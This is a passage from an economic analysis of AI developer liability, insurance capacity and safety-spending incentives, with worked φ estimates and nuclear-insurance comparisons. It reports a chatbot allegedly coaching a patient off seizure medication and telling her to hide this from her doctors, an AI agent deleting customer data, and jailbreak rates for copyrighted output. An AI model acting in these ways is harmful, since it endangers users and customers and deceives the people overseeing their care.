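| Armilla and parts of the Lloyd's market | False output and broader AI liability |
| Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC | Intellectual property claims and technology errors |
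| Apollo ibott | Liability for autonomous systems |
| Coalition | Deepfakes and AI-assisted cyberattacks |

The comparison relies on insurers' public statements, including marketing. Leung and colleagues treat its count of covered threats as an upper bound, because an insurer can advertise cover for "hallucination" but write a contract with conditions that few claims would meet.

Insurers find it hardest to cover the risk that one widely used model fails everywhere at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for $1 million each, and each business has a 1% chance a year of losing that amount to an AI error. If the errors are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost always pay between $70 million and $130 million. If all the businesses rely on the same model, and it fails for everyone in one year out of a hundred, the average cost is still $100 million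 a year, but the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then owe $10 billion at once. To honestly promise to pay those claims, it would need access to $10 billion from the first day.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, a few weeks before it first sold shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the prospectus warns that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident.

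A prospectus is a poor guide to how likely a disaster is. Shareholders can sue a company that fails to mention a risk, so companies mention nearly all of them. Anthropic's S-1, for example, lists both human extinction and the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as risk factors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, by combining several policies. In 2023, all American property and casualty insurers together had a surplus of around $1.1 trillion beyond what they already expected to owe. They also need that surplus for unexpected losses on the houses, cars and factories they insure. A $2 trillion AI disaster would use up all of it and leave about $900 billion unpaid.

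Anthropic's prospectus also discloses that insurance did not fully cover the $1.5 billion copyright settlement and that the company has given uncapped indemnities (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Each $100 million from insurers would have reduced Anthropic's own cost for the settlement by about 7%, though the company may pay some of that back in higher premiums.

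An uncapped indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, usually from particular kinds of claim, with no maximum. Suppose a business pays a developer $1 million a year and loses a $50 million lawsuit over the model's output. If the contract limited the developer's liability to one year's fees, the developer would bear 2% of the loss. With an uncapped indemnity that covered the claim, it would bear all of it. Unlike CrowdStrike's contracts, which protected the supplier from its customers' losses, these promises shift such losses to the supplier. They could make Anthropic's share of some customer harm very high, at least until it raises its fees to match. People who have no contract with Anthropic gain nothing directly from them.

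### Could a developer pay $20 billion?

Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines which developers could pay a court judgment of $20 billion, the limit on insurance. Using figures from mid-2025, Trout found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, since each had hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets and in yearly revenue. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived by raising more money, but only if the judgment didn't scare off their investors. Elon Musk's wealth and a large supercomputer put xAI in a stronger position than its revenue suggested.

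Those figures are now badly out of date. Trout valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the company sold shares in November 2026 at a price that made it worth $1.5 trillion. Musk's SpaceX now owns xAI, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts SpaceX's value at $1.765 trillion. OpenAI has no public share price, but The State of AI, an industry website, puts its value at $852 billion.

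The table applies the A/H formula to these companies, with market value as A and a maximum of 100%.

| Company | Market value | $20 billion loss | $200 billion loss | $2 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, including xAI | $1.765 trillion | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Meta | About $1.5 trillion | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| OpenAI | $852 billion | 100% | 100% | 43% |
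| A start-up worth $6 billion | $6 billion | 30% | 3% | 0.3% |

Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon were worth trillions in mid-2025, so they would also pass at $20 billion and $200 billion. The start-up's value is Trout's figure for Mistral.

These percentages are upper limits because they assume that every victim claims and wins in full, and earlier evidence on claim rates suggests that few victims do. If Anthropic has a 20% chance of being held liable for the $2 trillion loss, its expected share falls from 75% to 15%.

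A company's market value also doesn't show how much cash it has. Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), about four times the $20 billion judgment. But the prospectus shows that existing owners were selling some of the shares, and they received the money for those. EconoTimes also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 on revenue of $16.3 billion. A net loss can include large accounting charges that use no cash, so it doesn't show how fast the company is spending.

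A company without enough cash can sometimes pay victims in shares, as the California utility PG&E did for half of a $13.5 billion wildfire settlement. But shares are worth much less after a disaster. Suppose an accident does $2 trillion of harm and halves the profits that investors expect from Anthropic, cutting the company's value from $1.5 trillion to $750 billion. If the victims receive all the shares, the owners lose $1.5 trillion, or 75% of the harm, but the victims recover at most $750 billion, or 37.5%.

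Changes in a developer's stock price can alter the maximum share of a loss it could bear, even before any harm occurs. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reports that the first trades briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. On paper, this raised the maximum share of a $2 trillion loss that Anthropic could bear from 75% to 100% in one morning, although the company owned the same assets as the day before.

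SpaceX's figure may be the least reliable. If xAI is a legally separate subsidiary, the rule the Supreme Court upheld in *Bestfoods* could mean that xAI's victims can collect compensation only from xAI's own assets.

### Are limited assets the main problem?

Trout concludes that other pressures on developers matter at least as much as their limited assets. This contradicts his own papers from the year before, and he says it surprised him. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, and an insurer might be expected to stress limited assets because they are the textbook reason for making companies buy insurance. Two research organizations, not his employer, funded the work. Some conflict of interest remains, because he still recommends compulsory insurance for other reasons.

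Trout thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would run OpenAI and xAI much the same way even if the companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of an accident. He believes they care far more about winning a race that they see as deciding humanity's future. Companies also have little commercial reason to prepare for rare disasters, since customers seldom reward them for preventing something that may never happen.

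The growth in market values since 2025 supports Trout's argument about losses of $20 billion. But he chose that figure because insurers could cover it, and a disaster could cause larger losses. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and notes that someone might use AI to release a worse virus. Anthropic's market value is about 9% of that estimate.

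Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims. He still wants liability to play the leading role. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he rejects the view of van der Merwe and colleagues that liability should mainly fill gaps until regulators act. He thinks the law needs stronger penalties for smaller accidents, while there is still a company to sue.

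Much of the disagreement depends on how likely the largest disasters are. Give a developer worth $1.5 trillion a 1% yearly chance of a $20 billion accident, and assume it always pays what it can. Then add a $16 trillion catastrophe:

- **If the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year**, it accounts for almost 99% of the expected harm. The developer bears about 10% of the total.
- **If the chance is 1 in a million**, the smaller accident accounts for most of the expected harm, and the developer bears about 93%.

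The company's assets are the same in both cases. Someone who thinks trillion-dollar disasters are very unlikely can reasonably agree with Trout that money isn't the main constraint, but even a 0.1% chance each year is high enough that Weil's point has to be taken seriously, including for the richest developers.

### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

Nuclear power companies faced the same difficulty in the 1950s. An accident could do more damage than any of them could pay for, and most refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what they could owe and gave them a way to insure. Congress has since extended it to 2065.

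The money for victims now comes in layers:

1. **The plant's own insurance.** Each site must carry $500 million of cover, which it buys from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies.
2. **The rest of the industry.** If the damage is greater, every reactor owner in the country pays up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of at most about $25 million. With roughly 95 reactors, that adds $15.8 billion.
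3. **Nobody in particular.** Liability stops at the total of about $16.3 billion. Congress has promised to take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the remaining victims, but the law sets no money aside.

In a $100 billion accident, the nuclear industry would pay about 16% of the harm, and victims or taxpayers would bear the rest. The owner of the damaged reactor would pay only about $166 million beyond its insurance, or 0.17% of the harm, but it would also lose the reactor, which could cost it far more. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, while the cleanup cost about $1 billion.

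The second layer gives owners a reason to watch each other, because any of them can be billed for another's accident. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, that inspects plants and shares good practice. In one case it forced out two of a utility's top executives by passing unheeded warnings to the board and the government regulator. The industry also feared losing public trust and facing stricter regulation, so the shared bill was not its only motive.

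Nuclear insurers seem to have judged the risk well. American Nuclear Insurers inspects each plant and charges more to insure those with weaker engineering. Premiums in 1981 implied one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while an official study had estimated one per 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. Even so, the pool's maximum cover is not much higher, after inflation, than it was in 1957.

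The cap subsidizes reactor owners, because they don't pay for expected harm above it. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year in 1990. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. Across 95 reactors, these estimates put the total subsidy between $57 million and $2.1 billion a year.

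Such estimates vary because they depend on the probability of an accident that has never happened in the United States. A $100 billion accident would leave $83.7 billion above the cap. If each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident each year, the subsidy is $837,000 per reactor per year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the subsidy is $8.4 million. Estimates for AI would be less certain, since nuclear engineers have decades of records from similar reactors.

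### When nobody is left to pay

If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, hear the case or pay damages. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an extreme judgment-proof problem. The developer would pay nothing under any liability rule, and insurance would not help because no insurer would survive to pay the claim.

The developer's owners would still lose the company in an extinction. At the regulators' figure of $13 million per death, the loss of 8.2 billion people is about $107 quadrillion, not counting people who would have been born later. Anthropic's value of $1.5 trillion is 0.0014% of that. An extra one-in-a-million risk of extinction would cost society $107 billion in expected harm but the company's owners only $1.5 million in lost value. A company that considered only its market value would take that risk for $100 million of extra profit.

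The people who run AI companies would also die in a catastrophe that killed everyone, which gives them a strong reason for caution that doesn't appear in the company's accounts. Society still has a much stronger reason. An executive might accept a small risk of death for a good chance of wealth and a place in history, while everyone else would face the same risk with much less to gain.

According to the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must balance stockholders' financial interests against both the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, though, only stockholders can sue to enforce that duty.

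## Estimates for four kinds of AI harm

The formula for φ and the evidence so far give rough estimates of the average share of the loss that an uninsured developer bears in one case of each kind of harm. The developer probably bears less than 1% when a fraudster uses its model on strangers, and roughly a tenth when its agent or chatbot harms a customer. In a $2 trillion catastrophe, a developer worth $1.5 trillion might bear about 30%.

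| Harm | Low | Central | High | Evidence | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A business loses data to a faulty agent | 1% | 13% | 185% | CrowdStrike's lost sales (low) and fall in market value (high); defence costs in malpractice cases | Claim rate, chance of being paid, contract limit, lost customers |
| A user dies after chatbot advice | 0.8% | 8%, or 14% if publicity raises several inputs at once | 80% | Hospital claims and defence costs; reputational losses of British financial companies (high) | Number of deaths, claim rate, fraction recovered, fines, lost customers, chance of a scandal |
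| A stranger loses money to a fraudster | 0.1% | 0.8% | 9% | Malpractice defence costs and Meta's forecast of fines (high); studies of pollution and banks (no lost customers) | How many victims sue and win, central fine |
| A catastrophe costs $2 trillion | 13% | 30% | 75% | Anthropic's market value; CrowdStrike's share price | Chance that courts hold the developer liable, fall in its value if they don't |

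The truth could lie outside the low and high figures, which are not statistical limits. The hospital figures come from the section on medical, product and industrial harm; the British losses from the section on stock prices; Meta's forecast from the section on social media; and the company values from the section on insurance.

### A user's injury, worked in full

In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over her death. They say ChatGPT helped her reduce her daily dose of the seizure drug lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026) reports that the chatbot allegedly drew up a 25-day plan and told her to hide it from her doctors. No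 court has tested the claim that the chatbot contributed to her death.

An estimate of φ also has to cover deaths that lead to no lawsuit, so suppose that a chatbot's medical advice causes 20 deaths a year. At the regulators' value of $13 million per death, the harm is $260 million. If 20% of the families claim, half of those receive something, and they recover a quarter of the loss, then:

damages = $260 million × 20% × 50% × 25% = $6.5 million

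Defence costs of 19 cents per dollar of damages, as in the malpractice sample, add $1.2 million. Expected fines of $2 million and lost business of $10 million are guesses. The developer's total is $19.7 million:

φ = $19.7 million ÷ $260 million = 7.6%

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest alone.

| Input | Central value | Range tried | Resulting φ | Basis for the range |
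|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim rate | 20% | 2.5% to 60% | 5.0% to 13.5% | Hospital claim rate; upper end a guess |
| Chance of being paid | 50% | 28% to 73% | 6.3% to 9.0% | Malpractice claims without and with an error |
| Fraction recovered | 25% | 4% to 100% | 5.1% to 16.5% | Average malpractice payment; full compensation |
| Defence cost per dollar of damages | 19 cents | 10 cents to $1 | 7.4% to 9.6% | Guess |
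| Expected fines | $2 million | $0 to $50 million | 6.8% to 26% | Guess |
| Lost business | $10 million | $1 million to $197 million | 4.1% to 80% | Lower end a guess; upper end from the British study |
| Deaths caused, with the developer's costs unchanged | 20 | 10 to 200 | 15% to 0.8% | Guess |

Lost business raises the result the most. The $197 million comes from assuming a 1% annual chance of a scandal that costs OpenAI 2.31% of its $852 billion value. That percentage is the average reputational loss in the British cases with customer or investor victims. If the chance were 10%, the developer would expect to lose more than seven times the harm. That seems far too high, and the most likely mistake is applying a percentage from ordinary financial companies to a company as valuable as OpenAI. At the same percentage, a scandal would cost a $10 billion company only $231 million, and it isn't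 obvious that customers punish a company in proportion to its size.

Undetected deaths lower the result the most. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) points out that no system yet tracks AI harms, so the number of reported harms is a minimum. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates that ChatGPT responds inadequately in about 100,000 conversations a month with American teenagers about non-suicidal self-injury. It doesn't estimate how many of those conversations lead to harm, which is the number needed to estimate φ.

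The hospital evidence also supports two very different estimates. If 2.5% of those harmed made a claim, as in Utah and Colorado, and half of them recovered a quarter of their loss, damages would be 0.3% of the harm. But hospitals' malpractice premiums came to 10% of the cost of negligent injuries, mainly because badly hurt patients claim more often. Using 10% for damages and defence costs together would raise φ in the chatbot case from 7.6% to about 15%.

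The premiums are therefore probably the better guide for deaths. But a family may never learn what a relative asked a chatbot, whereas it knows which hospital treated them.

### When publicity moves several inputs at once

The inputs to this calculation affect one another, although it has so far treated them as unrelated. A widely reported death prompts other families to come forward, attracts better lawyers, and puts pressure on the company to settle. The news also reaches regulators and customers. In one week of October 2026, eight states and five sets of private plaintiffs sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the states' accusations resemble those that Meta had settled in August, so publicity about one company can also bring claims against another.

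This matters most for inputs that the formula multiplies together. Suppose one year in five brings a scandal:

| | Quiet year | Scandal year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a year | 80% | 20% | |
| Claim rate | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of being paid | 40% | 90% | 50% |
| Fraction recovered | 15% | 65% | 25% |
| Damages as a share of the harm | 0.6% | 35.1% | 7.5% |

The three average inputs are the same as before, but their product is 2.5%, a third of the true average of 7.5%. Using the true average raises expected damages from $6.5 million to $19.5 million and φ from 7.6% to 13.5%.

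Fines and lost business don't need this correction, because the formula adds them. If they all fall in scandal years, the developer's expected cost stays the same but varies much more from year to year. The developer bears 0.7% of the harm in a quiet year and 65% in a scandal year. A developer that has had only quiet years could easily conclude that harm costs it almost nothing.

The safest method is to describe a few complete situations, such as a quiet year and a scandal, calculate the developer's cost in each, and then average the results. Setting every input to its lowest or highest value at once is a useful check on the extremes, but it exaggerates the range unless all of them depend on publicity.

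### A business customer's loss from a faulty agent

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted three months of customer data at the company PocketOS in nine seconds. Its founder, Jer Crane, blamed the coding tool Cursor and Anthropic's model Claude Opus, among others. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that much of the internet blamed Crane. More generally, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that model developers, application builders, deployers and users all share responsibility, and that it is hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice.

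In a hypothetical case, a similar failure costs a business $100,000. Half of such customers ask the developer for compensation, and half of those receive 10% of their loss, the most their contracts allow. Expected damages are $2,500, and defence costs add about $500. Half of all such customers also leave, and each would have brought the developer $20,000 in future profit, so lost business adds $10,000. The developer's expected cost is $13,000, or 13% of the customer's loss. Every input except the defence costs is a guess.

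The contract limit could fail. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its liability caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" for what autonomous agents do, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Anthropic also says the law hasn't settled whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else. If courts ignored the limit in the invented case and awarded winning plaintiffs their full losses, φ would rise from 13% to about 40%.

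CrowdStrike's outage in July 2024 is the closest large example with figures for both the developer's losses and its customers'. In *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), the insurance company Parametrix estimated the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft. It expected cyber insurance to cover at most 10–20% of these losses, because many policies had low limits and high deductibles.

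CrowdStrike's own loss depends on whether it is measured by sales or market value. ABC News' *CrowdStrike estimates the tech meltdown caused by its bungling* reports a $60 million reduction in sales, which is 1.1% of the customers' $5.4 billion in losses. It also reports that the company's market value was still about $10 billion below its level before the outage, a drop equal to 185% of the customers' losses. At the worst point, the shares had fallen by nearly 25%, or more than $20 billion.

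The sales figure is too low because it leaves out legal bills and customers who would leave when their contracts ended. The share price reflects both, but investors may have overreacted, and they had already reversed part of the fall. Both percentages are too high in another respect, because they leave out losses to smaller customers and the public. If the total harm was $10.8 billion, the fall in market value was 93% of it.

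Customers could also give up their legal rights in return for compensation. A customer that accepted CrowdStrike's *Customer Commitment Package Terms & Conditions* settled all its claims over the incident, and the agreement extended to the customer's insurers. After a failure, an AI developer could make a similar offer before its customers knew how much they had lost, perhaps in free credits that cost it little.

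### A stranger's loss to a fraudster

In the hypothetical voice scam from the section on AI developers' payments, victims lost $9 million. Three of them sued the tool's developer, and one won $9,000, or 0.1% of the harm.

That leaves out the cost of defending the cases. Malpractice insurers spent an average of $52,521 defending each claim. At that rate, the developer would spend about $158,000 on three cases, or 1.8% of the harm, to avoid paying two of them. It would do better to pay all three victims in full, for $27,000 or 0.3%, unless it feared that this would attract more claims. Adding an expected fine of 0.5%, which is a guess, to that 0.3% gives the central estimate of 0.8%. The estimate includes nothing for lost customers, because the pollution and bank studies found no significant reputational loss when the victims were strangers.

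In the high estimate, the developer fights all three cases, loses one, and pays fines equal to 7.1% of the victims' losses. That is the highest share implied by Meta's internal forecast of fines for scam advertising, and it brings φ to about 9%. Meta earned billions of dollars from those advertisements, so regulators had a more obvious reason to fine it than they would have for fining an AI developer.

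Even a victim who traces the fraud to a model may lose in court. The developer could argue that the user broke the chain of causation between its conduct and the harm by jailbreaking the model (tricking it into ignoring its safeguards). *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that this defence should cover only sophisticated jailbreaks, since otherwise it would protect developers with weak safeguards.

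The developer also earns money from the fraudsters. Fifty accounts at $20 a month bring in $12,000 a year, more than the $9,000 that the winning victim received. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as part of a wider problem in which AI firms may benefit from activities that cause social harm. Because φ includes only the developer's costs, it slightly overstates the financial reason to stop this kind of fraud.

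### A catastrophe that costs $2 trillion

For the largest harms, the main limit is what the developer has to lose. Take a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its share sale. If courts hold it liable, its owners lose everything. If they don't, the company still loses part of its value, as customers leave and governments restrict it:

φ = $1.5 trillion × [q + (1 − q) × r] ÷ $2 trillion

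Here q is the chance that courts hold the company liable, and r is the fraction of its value that it loses if they don't. The central estimate uses 20% for q, which is a guess, and 25% for r, which is roughly how far CrowdStrike's shares had fallen at their lowest point. The outcomes with and without liability then each contribute $300 billion of expected loss, and φ is 30%. With a 5% chance of liability and a 13% fall, which matches CrowdStrike's shares after a partial recovery, φ is 13%. If liability is certain, φ is 75%.

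An outage is weak evidence of what would happen after a catastrophe hundreds of times as expensive, when a government might close the company regardless of what the courts decided. The company's size matters even more. With the same q and r, a start-up worth $6 billion would bear 0.12% of the harm.

Victims would collect much less than the owners lost. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its share sale. That is 6.6% of $2 trillion. The company's reported loss of $80.7 billion had hardly reduced its cash, because the loss came from a change in the accounting value of notes as the stock rose.

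Anthropic had also committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. If it went bankrupt and its suppliers claimed the full amount, victims with $2 trillion in claims would share the cash with them and get about $94 billion, or 4.7% of the harm. Suppliers could probably resell the computing power and would then claim less.

### A published calculation for copyright

Yu and colleagues offer a rare published attempt at part of this task. They estimate what a chatbot platform with 1,000 daily users might owe each year for reproducing copyrighted material. The model is GPT-4 Turbo, which is now old, but the same steps would work for a newer one:

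1. Each user sends ten queries a day, which makes 3.65 million a year.
2. About 1% of them are jailbreak attempts, the rate in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.
3. The model fails 0.6% of the time when HarmBench, a safety test, combines jailbreaks with requests for copyrighted text. That makes 219 infringing answers a year.
4. About 0.2% of infringements lead to a lawsuit. This compares 3,944 federal copyright cases in a year with about 2 million takedown notices, which ask websites to remove copied material. The platform can expect 0.44 lawsuits a year.
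5. A typical award is $31,591, based on 202 American awards from 2011 to 2020.

Multiplying these figures gives about $14,000 a year. Yu and colleagues round each factor and report roughly $10,000 as an illustration, not a prediction. A platform with a million daily users would owe about a thousand times as much.

Two of the steps are especially uncertain. Nobody knows what fraction of jailbreaks seek copyrighted text, so Yu and colleagues count them all. That count is too high for jailbreaks, but it leaves out ordinary requests that also produce copied text. The lawsuit rate comes from infringements that a copyright owner had already noticed. Few owners will ever see an answer in a private conversation, so the true rate could be much lower. Yu and colleagues also count every lawsuit as if it ended in an award.

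Using the typical award lowers the estimate. Yu and colleagues average the awards on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to the few very large ones, but expected liability depends on the ordinary average. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the ordinary average is about $400,000 and the expected liability is nearly $180,000 a year, thirteen times the estimate based on the typical award.

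The calculation omits defence costs, out-of-court settlements, lost customers, and lawsuits over how a developer obtained its training data, such as the one that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion. It also doesn't estimate what copyright owners lose, so it gives no value for φ. The $14,000 comes to $63 per infringing answer, so φ would be 210% if each answer cost an author the sale of a $30 book, and about 1.3% if each answer let someone avoid a $5,000 licence fee.

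### Why a company has no single φ

Suppose one developer causes all four kinds of harm in a year: $100 million to business customers, $260 million to users and $1 billion through fraud, plus a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe. Using the central estimates, its expected costs are:

| Harm | Expected harm | φ | Developer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty agents | $100 million | 13% | $13 million |
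| Chatbot advice | $260 million | 8% | $21 million |
| Fraud | $1 billion | 0.8% | $8 million |
| Catastrophe | $2 billion | 30% | $600 million |
| Total | $3.36 billion | 19% | $642 million |

The company bears 19% of the harm overall, but its share of each of the four harms is not close to that figure. Applying 19% to fraud would overstate the company's share more than twentyfold, and a safety budget based on the overall figure would repeat the error.

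The total also depends on the assumed chance of a catastrophe. If that chance were 1 in 100,000, the company's φ would be about 3%. The mix of harms also affects the total. If fraud doubled to $2 billion and nothing else changed, the company's φ would fall from 19% to 15%, even though the developer would pay $8 million more. Two developers with the same φ could therefore have very different reasons to be careful, one because it sells mainly to businesses that can leave and the other because it has a great deal to lose in a disaster.

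## What the share implies for safety spending

A company that cares only about profit will keep spending on safety as long as each extra dollar saves it at least a dollar. Society gains as long as each extra dollar prevents at least a dollar of harm. The developer saves only a fraction φ of the harm it prevents, so it stops earlier:

society stops when: harm prevented by the last dollar = $1

developer stops when: φ × harm prevented by the last dollar = $1

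A developer that bears 10% of the harm skips every precaution that would prevent between $1 and $10 of harm per dollar spent. The φ in this rule is the marginal share, meaning the developer's share of the additional harm that a precaution would prevent. The estimates for the four kinds of harm, from under 1% for fraud to about 30% for a catastrophe, are average shares, so they are only a rough guide to what a developer will spend.

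### A worked example

An AI system does $10 billion of expected harm if its developer spends nothing on safety. Spending s billion dollars reduces the harm, in billions, to

H(s) = 10 × 0.1 / (0.1 + s)

The first $100 million halves the harm to $5 billion, and it takes another $200 million to halve it again. The best budget follows in four steps:

1. The formula simplifies to 1 / (0.1 + s).
2. One more dollar of spending therefore prevents 1 / (0.1 + s)² dollars of harm.
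3. Society wants this to equal 1, which gives s = 0.9, or $900 million.
4. The developer wants φ / (0.1 + s)² to equal 1, which gives s = √φ − 0.1.

| φ | Safety spending | Remaining harm | Spending plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $900 million | $1 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 50% | $607 million | $1.4 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 10% | $216 million | $3.2 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 4% | $100 million | $5 billion | $5.1 billion |
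| 1% or less | Nothing | $10 billion | $10 billion |

At a share of 1%, the first dollar a developer spends on safety prevents $100 of harm but saves the developer only $1. At any lower share, the developer loses money on even the first dollar.

Most of the loss to society occurs when φ, the share of harm that developers bear, is already low. A fall in φ from 100% to 50% costs society about $120 million, while a fall from 10% to 1% costs it $6.6 billion. If the same relationship held for fraud, where the central estimate of φ is 0.8%, a developer would spend nothing to prevent it.

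### How quickly spending reduces harm

These results depend on the assumption that $100 million halves the harm. The next table changes that amount and keeps φ at 10%.

| Cost of halving the harm | Developer spends | Harm that remains | Society's best budget | Harm that would remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $90 million | $1 billion | $306 million | $0.3 billion |
| $100 million | $216 million | $3.2 billion | $900 million | $1 billion |
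| $1 billion | Nothing | $10 billion | $2.2 billion | $3.2 billion |

The developer spends the most on safety when safety is moderately expensive. When it is cheap, the developer doesn't need to spend much, and when it is very expensive, the developer chooses to spend little. A small safety budget could therefore mean either that the problem was easy to fix or that the developer has given up on it.

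The shortfall also depends on the shape of the curve. In the original example, each halving of harm costs more than the one before. If every halving instead cost the same $69 million, the first dollar would still prevent $100 of harm, but a developer with a 10% share would spend $230 million, which is half the best budget for society instead of a quarter. But that spending would leave ten times as much harm as the best budget would, compared with about three times in the original example. Comparing budgets alone can therefore make the shortfall look smaller than it is.

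### Why the best budget may be at most 37% of the loss

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to protect its data. They considered two families of curves for how risk falls as spending rises. The first includes the worked example and the risk function in Tsoy's supply-chain model. In the second, every halving of the risk costs the same. For both families, the best budget is at most about 37% of the loss the company would expect without the extra security.

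The proof is short for the second family. If a company expects to lose L, and spending s reduces the loss to L × e^(−ks), where k measures how well the spending works, then:

best budget ÷ L = ln(kL) / kL

This fraction reaches its maximum of 1/e, or 36.8%, when kL equals e, about 2.718. For the curve in the worked example, the maximum is 25%. A developer with a 4% share reaches it, spending $100 million when its own expected loss is $400 million. A developer with a 100% share spends 9% of its expected loss.

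Gordon and Loeb's original model covered only a company's own losses. In 2015 they and two colleagues extended it to include harm to others. In the extended model, the best budget for society is at most 37% of the total harm, or $3.7 billion for $10 billion of harm. A developer that bears 10% of that harm would spend at most $370 million. These limits are useful when nobody knows how well safety spending works. The developer in the earlier example, whose system enables $1 billion of fraud at an expected cost to itself of $8 million, would spend at most about $3 million on further prevention.

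The 37% is a ceiling, and the best budget is often far below it. That ceiling doesn't hold when safety requires a large one-off purchase. If a $9 million monitoring system would prevent a $10 million loss and nothing cheaper works, the company should spend the $9 million, which is 90% of the loss. Gordon and Loeb assume there are no such fixed costs, and they exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets.

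They also show that a company shouldn't always spend most where it is most vulnerable. In one of their examples, with $400,000 at stake, the best budget is zero if the chance of a successful attack is below about 10% or above about 70%. At the high end, spending a little achieves almost nothing. A developer might likewise conclude that it should spend nothing on preventing misuse of a model that anyone can download and alter.

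### How much society should spend to prevent extinction

Society's best budget for reducing the largest risk could be enormous. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value American agencies put on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 the economy produces per American in a year.

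How much of that it makes sense to spend depends on what the money achieves. Jones, an economist at Stanford University, builds a model with these inputs:

| Input | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0–2% |
| Part of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Part of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate | 50% | 0–99% |
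| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

(Jones writes the second input as φ, which is unrelated to the internalized share.) The baseline gives no weight to future generations. Even so, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best budget falls to 8.3%. Counting one future generation the size of today's population raises the baseline figure to 29.5%.

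Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the table. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP across these simulations and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of them. In the other third, it was almost always zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

The weakest input is how effective the spending is, since Jones chose the 50% figures without data on AI safety research. The best budget would be zero if spending were five times less effective than in the baseline, or if the initial risk were 0.1%. But Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Widening the range of initial risk to 0–10% raises the average budget to 20.7% of GDP.

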